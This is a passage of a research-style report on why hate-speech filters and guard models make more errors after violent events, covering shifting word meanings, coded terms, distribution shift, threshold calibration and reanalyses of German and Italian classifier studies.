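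A word that becomes hateful usually keeps its old meaning, so a filter cannot simply add it to a blocklist. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) built a lexicon of 19 English words that have both a harmless and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake", "curry" and "Karen". They started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and kept words that had at least one neutral and one offensive dictionary definition and appeared in both American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. A language model then checked the definitions without seeing the word, so that the word's current reputation could not influence the result.

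In the last automated step, two of Google's Gemini models judged the remaining 522 words, first in the role of a linguist from the early twentieth century and then in that of a modern one. A word counted as changed if a model's verdict differed between the two roles. Two runs of the same model had only about 20% of their words in common, so Franzese and colleagues pooled ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four by hand. Five of the final 19 were words they had picked in advance as clear examples. HALTT is therefore a good set of test cases but not an estimate of how many words have changed.

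"Snowflake" appears 10,836 times in the newspapers and 1,923 times in the modern posts. Blocking the word to catch the insult would also block weather reports. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, using a classifier that relied on word counts and a list of offensive words. They sorted its mistakes on Twitter posts by cause, and two annotators agreed on the cause of 178. Of these, 96 were harmless posts containing a word that can be offensive elsewhere, and 20 were offensive posts whose key word was missing from the list. A modern guard model should flag fewer harmless posts because it takes the rest of the sentence into account.

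### Words that become more hostile or more friendly

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some terms for Asian people became more offensive without changing whom they referred to. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give this as their example of a polarity shift. They cite earlier research on anti-Asian racism and did not measure the change themselves.

When a word becomes more hostile after an event, the score from a classifier trained earlier still reflects the word's old use. The classifier may therefore score messages containing the word too low, and a message that should just exceed the threshold may fall below it. This error is easy to overlook because the word is already in the training data, and some examples containing it may even have the right label.

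Words can also become less hostile, as when members of a group reclaim a slur. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test sentences for hate-speech detectors, showed that all four models it tested did far worse on reclaimed slurs than on hateful ones. They also misclassified most sentences that rejected hate, such as a statement that no Muslim deserves to die. The models seemed to rely partly on simple keyword rules. Detectors have improved since then, but one that still relies on such rules will lag behind changes in how people use a word.

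McGillivray and colleagues propose a way to measure polarity shifts. For each word, they calculate the share of posts containing it that have a negative tone, and then the relative change in that share:

(share in 2020 − share in 2019) ÷ share in 2019

A word whose share rose from 20% to 30% would score 0.5. After an attack, this measure would be hard to interpret, because the town's name would score high even if people used it only to mourn or share bad news.

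### Names that carry hate

In 2016, users began using the names of well-known internet products as code for ethnic groups so that platforms would not remove their posts. The name of a video-calling service stood for Jews because it resembles a slur. When Melillo and colleagues searched fringe platforms for 24 antisemitic terms in early 2024, this name produced 45% of the 47,186 posts they collected. By then the code had largely fallen out of use. Almost all of the posts containing the name were about the product, and the researchers set them aside. A filter that still blocked the word would have flagged about 21,000 posts, nearly all by mistake.

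After an attack, the name is more likely to be that of a place or a suspect. The false claim that one of the Bondi Beach gunmen was an Israeli named David Cohen used an ordinary name to blame Jews for the murder of Jews. Such a name gives a classifier no useful signal, so it has to detect hostility from the rest of the message. The hostility is clear when a user writes that everyone with a name like the suspect's should leave the country. But if the user writes only "another one" under the suspect's name, a reader needs to know who the suspect is and what the user thinks of the suspect's group. A guard model trained before the attack has no information about who the suspect is.

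Some general words are hostile only in context. Hyatt uses "Globalist" as a compliment when greeting loyal customers, but the word can also refer to a supposed Jewish loyalty to a worldwide order, as the American Jewish Committee's glossary explains. Kikkisetti and colleagues compared four language models on 132 posts they had collected using such terms. Ordinary BERT had an F1 score of 0.83, while two models specialised for hate speech scored 0.71 and 0.69. The researchers suggest that the specialised models gave too much weight to openly offensive words. The test is small, but it is a reason to doubt that a filter trained on blatant abuse will also recognise veiled abuse.

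### What changes within days

HALTT cannot show how fast words change. It compares newspapers that end in 1964 with posts that begin in 2001, so a change could have taken a month or a century. Newspaper editors also rarely printed insults, while much of the modern material comes from extremist forums, so a word could appear to have changed when people had long used it as an insult in speech. Franzese and colleagues acknowledge that this difference between the sources is probably why all 19 of their words became worse.

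McGillivray and colleagues searched slur lists and online dictionaries for words that had recently gained an offensive meaning, then checked which ones people on Twitter used offensively more often in 2020 than in 2019. They found only 21. One was "beta", which had no offensive uses in the 2019 sample and eight in the 2020 sample, where it meant a weak man. Some of the 21 were already insults before 2019 and had only become more common.

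A classifier trained on posts from late 2018 and 2019 did almost as well overall on posts from 2020 as the same design trained on 2020 data, with average F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.91. The newer and much larger training set did raise recall for offensive posts from 93% to 98%. McGillivray and colleagues took their samples for tracking word meanings from the beginning of March, before most pandemic lockdowns and the killing of George Floyd. Their 21 words are therefore a guide to how slowly meanings change in fairly ordinary times, and a crisis could speed this up.

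The clearest link between an event and a particular coinage comes from *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism. It traces several expressions from 4chan and similar forums to larger platforms, using about 305,000 antisemitic posts and monthly counts that go back several years. One expression is an invented number that mocks the count of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its use on forums had been steady for years. In October 2023, as the war in Gaza began, its use rose sharply on X but hardly changed on 4chan.

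People had picked up an existing word for the war instead of coining one. An existing word is much easier for a filter to handle than a new one, because it could already be in the filter's training data. Monthly counts cannot show whether the rise in the word's use took days or weeks, and Benzoni notes that influential users or a platform's ranking algorithm can also trigger such a rise.

Other expressions spread without any single event. A derogatory word for processed food, based on a conspiracy theory that Jews use it to weaken everyone else, stayed almost entirely on forums through 2023 and surged on several platforms only in late 2025. Health and wellness influencers helped to spread it. Melillo and colleagues already had this word on their search list at the start of 2024, so a company that followed such research could have prepared for the surge. By contrast, slurs built on an openly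 homophobic suffix mostly stayed on 4chan, which accounted for nearly three quarters of their uses. Benzoni argues that a word spreads more easily when outsiders can mistake it for harmless slang. If he is right, the new words that reach a mainstream product will tend to be the hardest to recognise with a filter.

A filter may not have learned a word that appears on fringe forums, because developers often remove toxic text from the data they use to train language models. *IYKYK (2025)* warns that this may limit how well models understand extremist language. The paper tests their understanding of extremist vocabulary using 19.4 million posts from a white-supremacist forum and a misogynist one.

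Names and rumours spread much faster. For example, the claim that a Bondi Beach gunman was Jewish spread within two days. The emoji code that CyberWell found may also have been new, but the material CyberWell collected does not show whether people had used the code before the attack.

In the first days after an event, people seem mostly to reuse existing words, some of them from fringe forums, and to direct them at new people and places. It usually takes months or years for words to gain new meanings or for coined words to spread widely. But this conclusion depends partly on how researchers find words. HALTT includes only words with a Wiktionary entry, McGillivray and colleagues started from published lists, and Benzoni collected posts with about 1,000 known keywords. A nickname coined on the day of an attack and dropped a week later would probably not appear in any of these studies.

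### Finding coded terms in time

Researchers have tried to find coded terms before they become widely known. In March 2024, Melillo and colleagues asked three groups to find new antisemitic expressions in posts from January and February. One group only read posts, 100 for each known search term. Another used software to process the whole collection, and a mixed group had a person check the software's proposals. A term counted as a success if it was antisemitic, new and present in at least 20 posts in March. In the table, precision and recall refer to terms instead of messages, and recall is measured only against successes that at least one group found.

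| | People only | Software only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Terms submitted | 59 | 129 | 40 |
| Successes | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Precision | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| Recall | 31% | 47% | 38% |
| Hours of human work | 28 | 45 | 41 |

The software's precision looks better than it was. It first produced 815 terms, which three people cut to 129 before the comparison, and the 15 successes are less than 2% of the original list. The judges also came from the people-only group, so they assessed their own work as well as their rivals'. The software took the most human time because its operator tried many settings, and a second search would probably be faster.

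The three groups found 32 new terms between them, but only five of these appeared in more than one group's list. The people-only and software-only groups had no terms in common. When two searches of the same posts find entirely different terms, both have probably missed many more, so the true recall of all three groups must be lower than the table shows.

The search was also slow compared with a crisis. It took 19 days, covered posts up to two months old, and needed the March posts to confirm that a term was in use. A company could work faster, but any method that waits for a term to become frequent will miss its first appearances.

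Kikkisetti and colleagues automated more of the work. Their program collects phrases that are frequent and distinctive in posts from fringe platforms, then drops those that were already on the search list or that openly mention Jews. It compares the words around each remaining phrase with the words around known coded terms, and labels the phrase as probably antisemitic if they are similar. The best version started from 94 phrases, 29 of which were antisemitic by the researchers' standard. It identified 83% of those 29, with a precision of 63% and an F1 score of 0.72. Its false alarms included "big part" and "New York City". The program considers only phrases of two or three words, so it cannot find a single coined word or a surname.

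Finding terms is useful only if knowing them makes a filter better. Kikkisetti and colleagues report that it does, but their figures cannot all be right. On their 132 test posts, a classifier that read whole posts had a reported recall of 0.83, and adding a second classifier that focused on known coded terms raised recall to 1, with a precision of 0.92. The combined system flags a post if either classifier does, so it must keep every false alarm from both. Yet the reported scores imply that the second classifier wrongly flagged about 34 of the 37 harmless posts, while the combined system wrongly flagged only about eight. A classifier that flags nearly everything will also have high recall whether or not it interprets the terms correctly.

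Benzoni doubts that listing terms can work at all, because people coin new ones faster than companies can block them. He argues that filters based on embeddings, the numbers a language model uses to represent meaning, fail too, because disguised terms appear among ordinary talk about food or entertainment. He reports no test of such a filter, and his own data suggests he may be too pessimistic. Only 30% to 50% of the posts that matched ISD's keywords were relevant, so blocking on keywords alone would have been wrong at least half the time, but a language model given a detailed definition of antisemitism sorted those posts with an F1 score of 0.87. However, the model only had to sort posts already selected with keywords that ISD had developed over several years.

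## How a change in hate speech turns into filter errors

On the day of an attack, the filter stays the same, but its errors change because the messages change. More abuse of a familiar kind, a surge of messages about one religion, and a harmless phrase becoming an insult each cause different errors.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a message as the filter receives it, and let y be its correct label, which is 1 if the message is hateful and 0 if it is harmless. P(y) describes the prevalence of hateful messages, P(x) describes the mix of messages, and P(y|x) is the probability that a message with a given text is hateful. Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these quantities changes and what stays the same.

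Hate speech can become more or less common while hateful and harmless messages each look the same as before. P(y) then changes and P(x|y) does not, which is usually called prior probability shift. For example, people might post four times as much of the same abuse.

In covariate shift, the mix of messages, P(x), changes, but the probability that a given text is hateful, P(y|x), does not. After an attack, for example, people may write more about one religion and less about football.

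When what counts as hateful changes, the same text needs a different label. This change in P(y|x) is called concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2024 survey, gives the example of a chest X-ray pattern that used to mean bacterial pneumonia but after 2020 might mean COVID-19. In hate speech, one cause is a change in meaning, as when "another one" under a suspect's name becomes an attack on the suspect's group. Another is a change in the rules. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, a study of reader comments at a German newspaper, mention new hate-speech regulations and managers who decide to tolerate more.

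A classifier that sees only the text gives the same text the same score, whatever has happened since its training. For this reason, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift and expect any remedy to involve further training, possibly on new labelled examples. A guard model that reads a written policy might need new instructions rather than further training.

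The three shifts can occur together, and a change in prevalence also changes P(y|x). Take the message "they should all go home", which some people write about immigrants and others about a losing football team. If hateful messages become four times as common and nothing else changes, a larger share of the people who write this message will mean immigrants, so it is more likely to be hateful even though nobody uses it in a new way. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also doubt that real shifts fit the textbook types. In an epidemic, for example, more people have the disease and the symptoms may change too.

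Researchers use different names for these changes. González and colleagues list seven other names for prior probability shift alone. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) tried to standardise the vocabulary, but *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) reports that researchers who study data streams commonly call any change "concept drift". Justen and colleagues divide concept drift into "real" drift, a change in P(y|x), and "virtual" drift, which includes changes in the mix of messages and changes in the share that is abusive. Two papers that report concept drift may therefore describe different changes.

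### A worked example

The filter and the attack in this example are invented, but the prevalence is realistic. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 random Twitter posts from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the posts were hateful, with country figures ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

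Suppose a filter with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks a million messages a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are hateful. It catches 4,000 hateful messages, misses 1,000, and wrongly flags 9,950 of the 995,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore about 29% and its F1 score about 0.42.

After an attack, prevalence rises to 2% and nothing else changes. The filter now misses 4,000 hateful messages instead of 1,000. It also catches 16,000, and false alarms fall slightly to 9,800 because there are fewer harmless messages. Precision therefore rises to 62% and the F1 score to 0.70, even though four times as many hateful messages get through.

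For the same reason, filters look more precise on research datasets than they are in use. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that 0.16% of posts on Nigerian Twitter were hateful, compared with 31% of the examples in English hate-speech datasets. The invented filter would have a precision of 97% on such datasets and 11% on the Nigerian posts, so published scores need to be recalculated for a realistic prevalence before they are compared.

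Whether recall stays at 80% depends on why prevalence rises. *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) gives the example of an epidemic, in which more people are ill but their symptoms are the same, so a test based on symptoms detects the same share of patients. Webb and Ting (2005) had warned in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance* against relying on stable error rates when a class contains subclasses that may grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach thought the warning overstated in general but accepted it for cases such as mobile-phone fraud, where a detector's recall may change if one kind of fraudster becomes more common than the others. Hate speech after an attack is more like fraud than like the epidemic, because abuse of some groups grows much faster than abuse of others.

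Suppose the filter's recall is 85% on familiar hate, such as slurs in its training data, and 60% on new hate, such as recent code words and rumours. Before the attack, 80% of hateful messages are familiar, so overall recall is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%. After the attack, only 40% are familiar, and overall recall falls to 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70%. Recall on each kind is unchanged, but overall recall falls because familiar hate has only doubled, from 4,000 messages to 8,000, while new hate has grown twelvefold, from 1,000 to 12,000. The filter now misses 6,000 messages, 4,800 of them new hate.

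González and colleagues call this pattern local covariate shift, because one part of a class grows faster than the rest. It would be a simple change in prevalence if developers had labelled familiar and new hate as separate classes, but nobody has those labels at onset. A filter can also receive a different mix of hate without any crisis. In the posts that Tonneau and colleagues collected, religious hate made up 41% of hate in India and was absent in Kenya. They also found that academic datasets emphasise different groups from the ones people on Twitter attack most.

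Harmless messages change as well. Suppose the filter flags 5% of harmless messages that name the affected group and 1% of other harmless messages. Before the attack, 2% of harmless messages name the group, so the overall false positive rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.08%, which the earlier steps rounded to 1%. After the attack, people post news, mourn and offer support, and 15% of harmless messages name the group. The false positive rate rises to 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.6%. Almost half of false alarms now involve messages that name the group, compared with less than a tenth before.

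The table adds these changes one at a time.

| | Before the attack | More hate | Also more new hate | Also more harmless messages about the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages | 5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Missed hateful messages | 1,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| False alarms | 9,950 | 9,800 | 9,800 | 15,680 |
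| Precision | 29% | 62% | 59% | 47% |
| F1 score | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

### What "degrade" can mean

Saying that filters degrade in a crisis can mean that they miss more hateful messages, that their recall falls, or that they raise more false alarms. Each can happen without the others. If the number of hateful messages quadruples and recall stays the same, the filter misses four times as many, but retraining it on the same kinds of hate would help little. Lower recall means that the filter catches a smaller share of hate, which is a better reason to retrain it. False alarms can increase with no change in recall, and they affect different people, many of whom may belong to the group under attack. The F1 score may not show any of these changes, and in the example it ends higher than it began.

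Separating the effect of prevalence from the effect of content in real data requires a controlled comparison. Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, trained ten language models to detect hate in Twitter posts from March 4 to 14, 2015. They compared training only on earlier posts with training on an equally large set that included some posts from those days. Using only earlier posts reduced accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the earlier posts also contained a smaller share of hate. When the two training sets had equal shares of hate, the gap shrank but did not disappear, so content seems to have mattered too. The test is small, with 1,475 posts from 11 days, and the posts came from searches for particular events.

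Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022), in *Building for Tomorrow*, also made each label's share of the data the same in every year before measuring how classifiers' performance changed over time. None of their three tasks was hate-speech detection. Performance fell less on book reviews, where the language is fairly stable, than on social media posts about varied subjects.

A developer who finds a loss in performance can try to trace its cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the loss into a part due to a change in P(x) and a part due to a change in P(y|x). This needs labelled examples from the new period, but a sample too small for retraining may be large enough for a diagnosis. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups with especially large losses, since an average can hide them. The user has to choose a minimum subgroup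 size in advance, so the search could miss a small community that suddenly faces a lot of abuse.

### Why a fixed threshold can stop working

Operators often choose a threshold by running the filter on a sample of harmless messages and finding the score that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, explains that the resulting false positive rate holds only for harmless traffic that resembles the sample. In the worked example, a threshold chosen to flag 1% of harmless messages flags 1.6% after the attack, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

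A small change in the false positive rate can create a lot of work for human reviewers, because there are so many harmless messages. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts. The paper tests a way of choosing thresholds with a statistical guarantee on the false positive rate. But the guarantee assumes that the messages used to set the threshold are interchangeable with later messages, which is unlikely just after an attack.

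*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a similar problem in computer security, where malicious material changes quickly but harmless material stays fairly stable. Companies retrain security filters constantly, and Berlin's method adjusts the new model's scores so that each score keeps the same false positive rate. On held-out data, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the intended one for targets between 0.1% and 10%, so a target of 1% would be off by at most about 0.02 percentage points. A violent event changes harmless messages too, which removes the stability this method relies on.

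Moving the threshold after an attack cannot reverse both the rise in false positives and the drop in recall. Raising it brings the false positive rate back to 1% but lowers recall, which has already fallen to 70%, even further. To improve both rates at once, the filter has to become better at distinguishing hateful messages from other messages.

### When scores are not probabilities

Some operators set a threshold by probability, for example by blocking every message that is more likely than not to be hateful. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of messages with a score of 0.7 are hateful. As González and colleagues point out, a classifier generally cannot be well calibrated both before and after a change in prevalence.

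If hateful and harmless messages each look the same as before, the correction follows from Bayes' rule. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and

new odds that a message is hateful = old odds × (new odds of prevalence ÷ old odds of prevalence)

When prevalence rises from 0.5% to 2%, the odds that any given message is hateful increase by a factor of about 4.1. A message with a calibrated score of 0.5 before the attack now has an 80% chance of being hateful, and one with a score of 0.2 has a 50% chance. An operator who wants to block whatever is probably hateful should lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.2. An operator who wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless messages should keep the threshold unchanged, because a change in prevalence alone does not affect the false positive rate. If harmless messages about the group also increase, as in the example, that operator should raise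 the threshold.

The correction also requires the new prevalence, which nobody knows at onset. One way to estimate it, known as adjusted classify and count, uses the share of messages that the filter flags:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the worked example, when only prevalence has changed, the filter flags 2.58% of messages, and the formula gives (2.58% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 2%, which is correct. When there is also more new hate, an operator who still assumes 80% recall gets about 1.7%, which is too low. Adding the extra harmless messages raises the estimate to 2.5%, which is too high. González and colleagues tested six estimation methods on Amazon product reviews and found that none handled every kind of shift.

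Guard models' scores may be poorly calibrated even without a crisis. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine such models on public benchmarks. They grouped each model's verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. They say an average gap above 10 percentage points is usually considered poor. The best model for prompts, WildGuard, averaged 14.4. Llama Guard 3 averaged 16.1 but ranged from 7.6 to 33.4 depending on the dataset, so an operator could not expect a single correction to its scores to work on other messages.

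Several of the models were overconfident, with most of their confidence levels between 90% and 100%. This makes adjusting the threshold less useful. If a filter gives a hateful message a score of 0.01, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 will not catch it. Single words also had a large effect on scores. The first Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" only 18%. Newer guard models may do better on both counts, but these results are a reason to check before treating a score as a probability.

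A filter's high confidence is not evidence that it still works. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated an update to the language model that supplied safety classifiers with their input. Afterwards, the classifiers could keep an average confidence of 70% to 75% while their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each class) was only 50% to 55%, close to guessing. Because the simulated change was a model update, the result does not show how often changes in language have the same effect.

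### When a shift does no harm

Many shifts hardly affect a filter. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that operators should care less about the type of shift than about whether errors rise beyond an agreed tolerance. A classifier that separates two classes well can still do so when prevalence or the mix of messages changes. If a hate filter handles condolences correctly, a surge of condolences will cause few errors. But no real hate filter is the best possible classifier, and *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a change in the mix can hurt any classifier that falls short of that standard.

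A shift can even improve a filter's results. If the surge in the worked example had consisted mainly of old slurs, so that 95% of hateful messages were familiar, recall would have risen from 80% to almost 84%. This is plausible for some events, since people seem to mostly reuse existing words in the first days of a crisis.

Software that detects shifts in data cannot always distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined classifiers for data in tables, such as bank and hospital records. On four datasets, accuracy fell by less than about five percentage points, which the paper counts as harmless, yet every standard shift detector reacted strongly. A similar detector on a chatbot might raise an alarm after an attack simply because many people were asking about the attack.

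However, an accuracy limit would be a bad choice for a hate filter. In the worked example, accuracy falls only from 98.9% to 97.8% while the number of missed messages rises sixfold, so the crisis would count as harmless under the five-point limit. Because hate is rare, an operator needs separate limits for recall and the false positive rate.

Checking those limits requires labelled messages, because a classifier's errors on new data can't be computed directly without labels, as *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting shifts, notes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) warns that a safety classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% gives no error signal, and that periodic checks may find the problem only after days or weeks. Leong tested a monitor that compares recent scores with earlier ones. It detected about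 87% of the artificial shifts, after an average of about 40 messages. But most of the shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the monitor may have reacted to a rise in prevalence while the classifier worked as well as before. After such an alarm, people would still have to label a sample of messages, including some that the filter had passed, to find out whether recall had fallen.

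## Older classifiers tested before and during a crisis

Between 2020 and 2024, several research groups tested whether hate-speech classifiers get worse as their training data ages, and a few of the tests happened to span a crisis. The classifiers they tested are now mostly outdated. The simplest counted only words from a fixed list. The rest used the language model BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which the researchers trained further on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled posts. Today's guard models are far larger and learn from up to millions of examples. Until the tests by Di Bonaventura and colleagues in 2025, research on how hate-speech classifiers age had relied on BERT-based or simpler models.

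### German newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

The study closest to a test at onset uses comments that readers sent to one of Germany's largest newspapers between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators read every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of the 256,173, or 6.6%. Justen and colleagues also received the rejected comments, which researchers who collect posts from a public website never see. They randomly discarded most of the accepted comments to leave equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones overall.

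They then trained two classifiers with the same automated procedure. The first was trained only on comments sent before the test period, which ran from November 2019 to June 2020. The second was trained on an equally large sample of comments from the whole 20 months, and about a third of that sample came from the test period. Neither classifier was tested on comments used to train it.

| Month | F1, older comments only | F1, comments from all 20 months | Gap |
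|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The gap averaged 0.036 from November to February and 0.097 from March to June. It widened just as commenters began writing much more about the pandemic. The word "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February and 3,019 times in March and April. The gap had not grown steadily before March, so four more months of ageing would probably not have doubled it without the pandemic.

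The score of the classifier with older training data fell from 0.655 to 0.473, and the score of the one with newer data fell by two thirds as much. Old training data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of the first fall. The comments may have become harder to judge, or the share of abusive ones may have changed, but either change would have affected both classifiers because they judged the same comments. They also had the same design and the same amount of training data. The gap between their scores therefore mostly reflects the dates of the training comments, an effect that one classifier's scores alone could not isolate.

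The gap still does not measure exactly how much an update would have helped in March 2020. The second classifier was also trained on comments sent in April, May and June, which a live filter could not have had at the time. But two thirds of its training comments were from before the test period, so a classifier trained mainly on recent comments might have done better. Justen and colleagues suggest that the large share of old comments is one reason the second classifier's score also fell.

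In several months the F1 score is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for a single class, so the published scores must be averages over abusive and acceptable comments. If they are plain averages, random guessing would give a recall of 0.5. In March, recall was 0.603 for the classifier with older data and 0.677 for the one with newer data. The gap had grown from 0.029 in February to 0.074, but more than half of that growth came from the newer classifier improving. The averages also don't show whether the older classifier missed more abuse or rejected more acceptable comments.

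Both classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs in their training data. If a comment blamed a minority for the virus, the older one would have ignored "corona" and classified the comment by its remaining words. A modern guard model that had never seen the word would still process it together with the rest of the sentence, so its performance could drop much less.

The labels are decisions by moderators, who reject comments for racism and sexism but also for other reasons. The moderators may have changed their standards when the pandemic began. Only the classifier with newer data could have learned a new standard, so part of the wider gap could reflect a change in rules rather than language. The pandemic also differs from most attacks, which leave the news much sooner. It dominated the news for months and affected almost every other topic, and the gap was still 0.099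 in June.

### The Hanau shooting in the same data

The test period also includes the attack of February 19, 2020, when a far-right gunman killed nine people with immigrant backgrounds in the German town of Hanau. The town's name appears 123 times in the comments from January and February, as often as "corona", and it was new to the classifier trained on older comments. Yet the February gap of 0.043 was within the range of the gaps in the three previous months.

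This could mean that the attack made little difference, perhaps because people expressed their hostility in words that both classifiers had been trained on. But a short failure may also be averaged out in a monthly figure. If the gap had been as wide as in March for three or four days after the shooting and at its November-to-January average for the rest of the month, the February figure would have been about 0.042 to 0.045, close to the actual one. This estimate is rough because F1 scores do not average exactly over days and people probably commented more after the attack.

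The comparison could also miss an effect, however long it lasted, if neither classifier could use the new word. A name that appears 123 times in a quarter of a million comments may not be among the 3,000 most frequent terms, even in training data that includes February. The second classifier would then have had no advantage, and the gap would have stayed small however badly both classifiers handled comments about Hanau. Daily figures and a full list of the words each classifier used would help settle this.

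### A fall in Italian scores that prevalence can explain

The most dramatic figures come from an Italian study, *Time of Your Hate* (Florio, Basile and colleagues, 2020), which tested two classifiers for a website that monitors hate against migrants, Muslims and Roma on Italian Twitter. Both were trained on about 11,000 posts from 2015 to 2017 and tested on about 2,000 posts a month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score fell by 0.227 for AlBERTo, an Italian version of BERT, and by 0.284 for a simpler classifier. Justen and colleagues wrote that such a drop would make the classifiers far less usable in practice, and in 2026 Franzese and colleagues still cited the study as evidence of sharp drops in performance.

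However, the share of hateful posts in the test data also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, and recall rose. This table shows the false positive rates implied by the published figures, and includes a version of AlBERTo that Florio and colleagues trained on the five most recent months.

| AlBERTo | September 2018 | February 2019 | February 2019, trained on September to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 32.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
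| Recall | 53.5% | 70.7% | 53.9% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 24% | 9% |
| Precision | 60% | 22% | 36% |
| F1 score | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

If AlBERTo had kept its September recall and false positive rate, the lower share of hateful posts alone would have reduced its F1 score to about 0.32, slightly below its actual score in February. For the simpler classifier, the same calculation gives 0.25, and its actual score was 0.26. Both scores therefore fell almost exactly as much as they would have if the classifiers had not become any worse at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. Florio and colleagues mention the lower share of hate as a likely factor but attribute the decline mainly to changes in topic and language.

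Training on newer data raised AlBERTo's F1 score on the February posts from 0.33 to 0.43, even though the retrained version caught less hate. The score rose because the classifier flagged far fewer harmless posts, which greatly improves precision when only one post in twelve is hateful. Recall minus the false positive rate was almost the same for both versions, at 0.47 and 0.45, so retraining seems to have made AlBERTo less likely to flag posts in general, not better at recognising new kinds of hate. An operator could have achieved much of the same effect by raising the older version's threshold.

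Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators found less hate in the later posts partly because their guidelines used examples from earlier years. If the annotators overlooked new forms of hate, the reported recall for the later months is too high.

Topics changed quickly. Florio and colleagues found the words that set each month apart by dividing each word's share of the month's text by its share of the training text. In January 2019 the leading words were about a rescue ship that the Italian government had refused to let into port. In November and December many were about a United Nations agreement on migration. Few topics lasted more than a month. The period had a steady turnover of news rather than a single crisis, and AlBERTo's recall fluctuated without a downward trend.

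The top word for December 2018 was "Strasbourg", the city where a gunman killed five people near a Christmas market on December 11. Florio and colleagues do not examine the attack, but their figures allow a rough comparison with the month before. From November to December, AlBERTo's recall rose from 64% to 70%, and its false positive rate rose from about 23% to 27%, the highest of the six months. This is consistent with a filter flagging more harmless posts after an attack rather than missing more hate, but the evidence is weak because most of the month's posts were probably about other things.

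A later Italian study covered a real crisis but had no labels for measuring the crisis's effect on the classifier. In *Hate Speech and Topic Shift in the Covid-19 Public Discourse*, Florio, Basile and Patti (2021) ran AlBERTo on 3.3 million pandemic-related posts from February to April 2020. It flagged up to 6% of posts a day in mid-February and at the end of April, but almost none on some days in between. They concluded that it had missed a considerable amount of hate, since similar collections usually contain more. That may be right, but people posting about lockdown rules and hospitals may also have attacked migrants less often than people posting about migration.

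### A cooking show and four other collections

The problem of changing prevalence is avoidable. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, used five existing collections of posts in four languages and kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test data. For each collection, they trained a classifier on posts from the whole period and tested it on other posts from the same period. They then repeated this with the earliest 70% of posts for training and the latest 15% for testing. These are the results for the best classifier they trained on each collection:

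| Collection | Period covered | Recall, mixed dates | Recall, latest posts | False positive rate, mixed dates | False positive rate, latest posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, racism and sexism | 33 months | 84% | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 50% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
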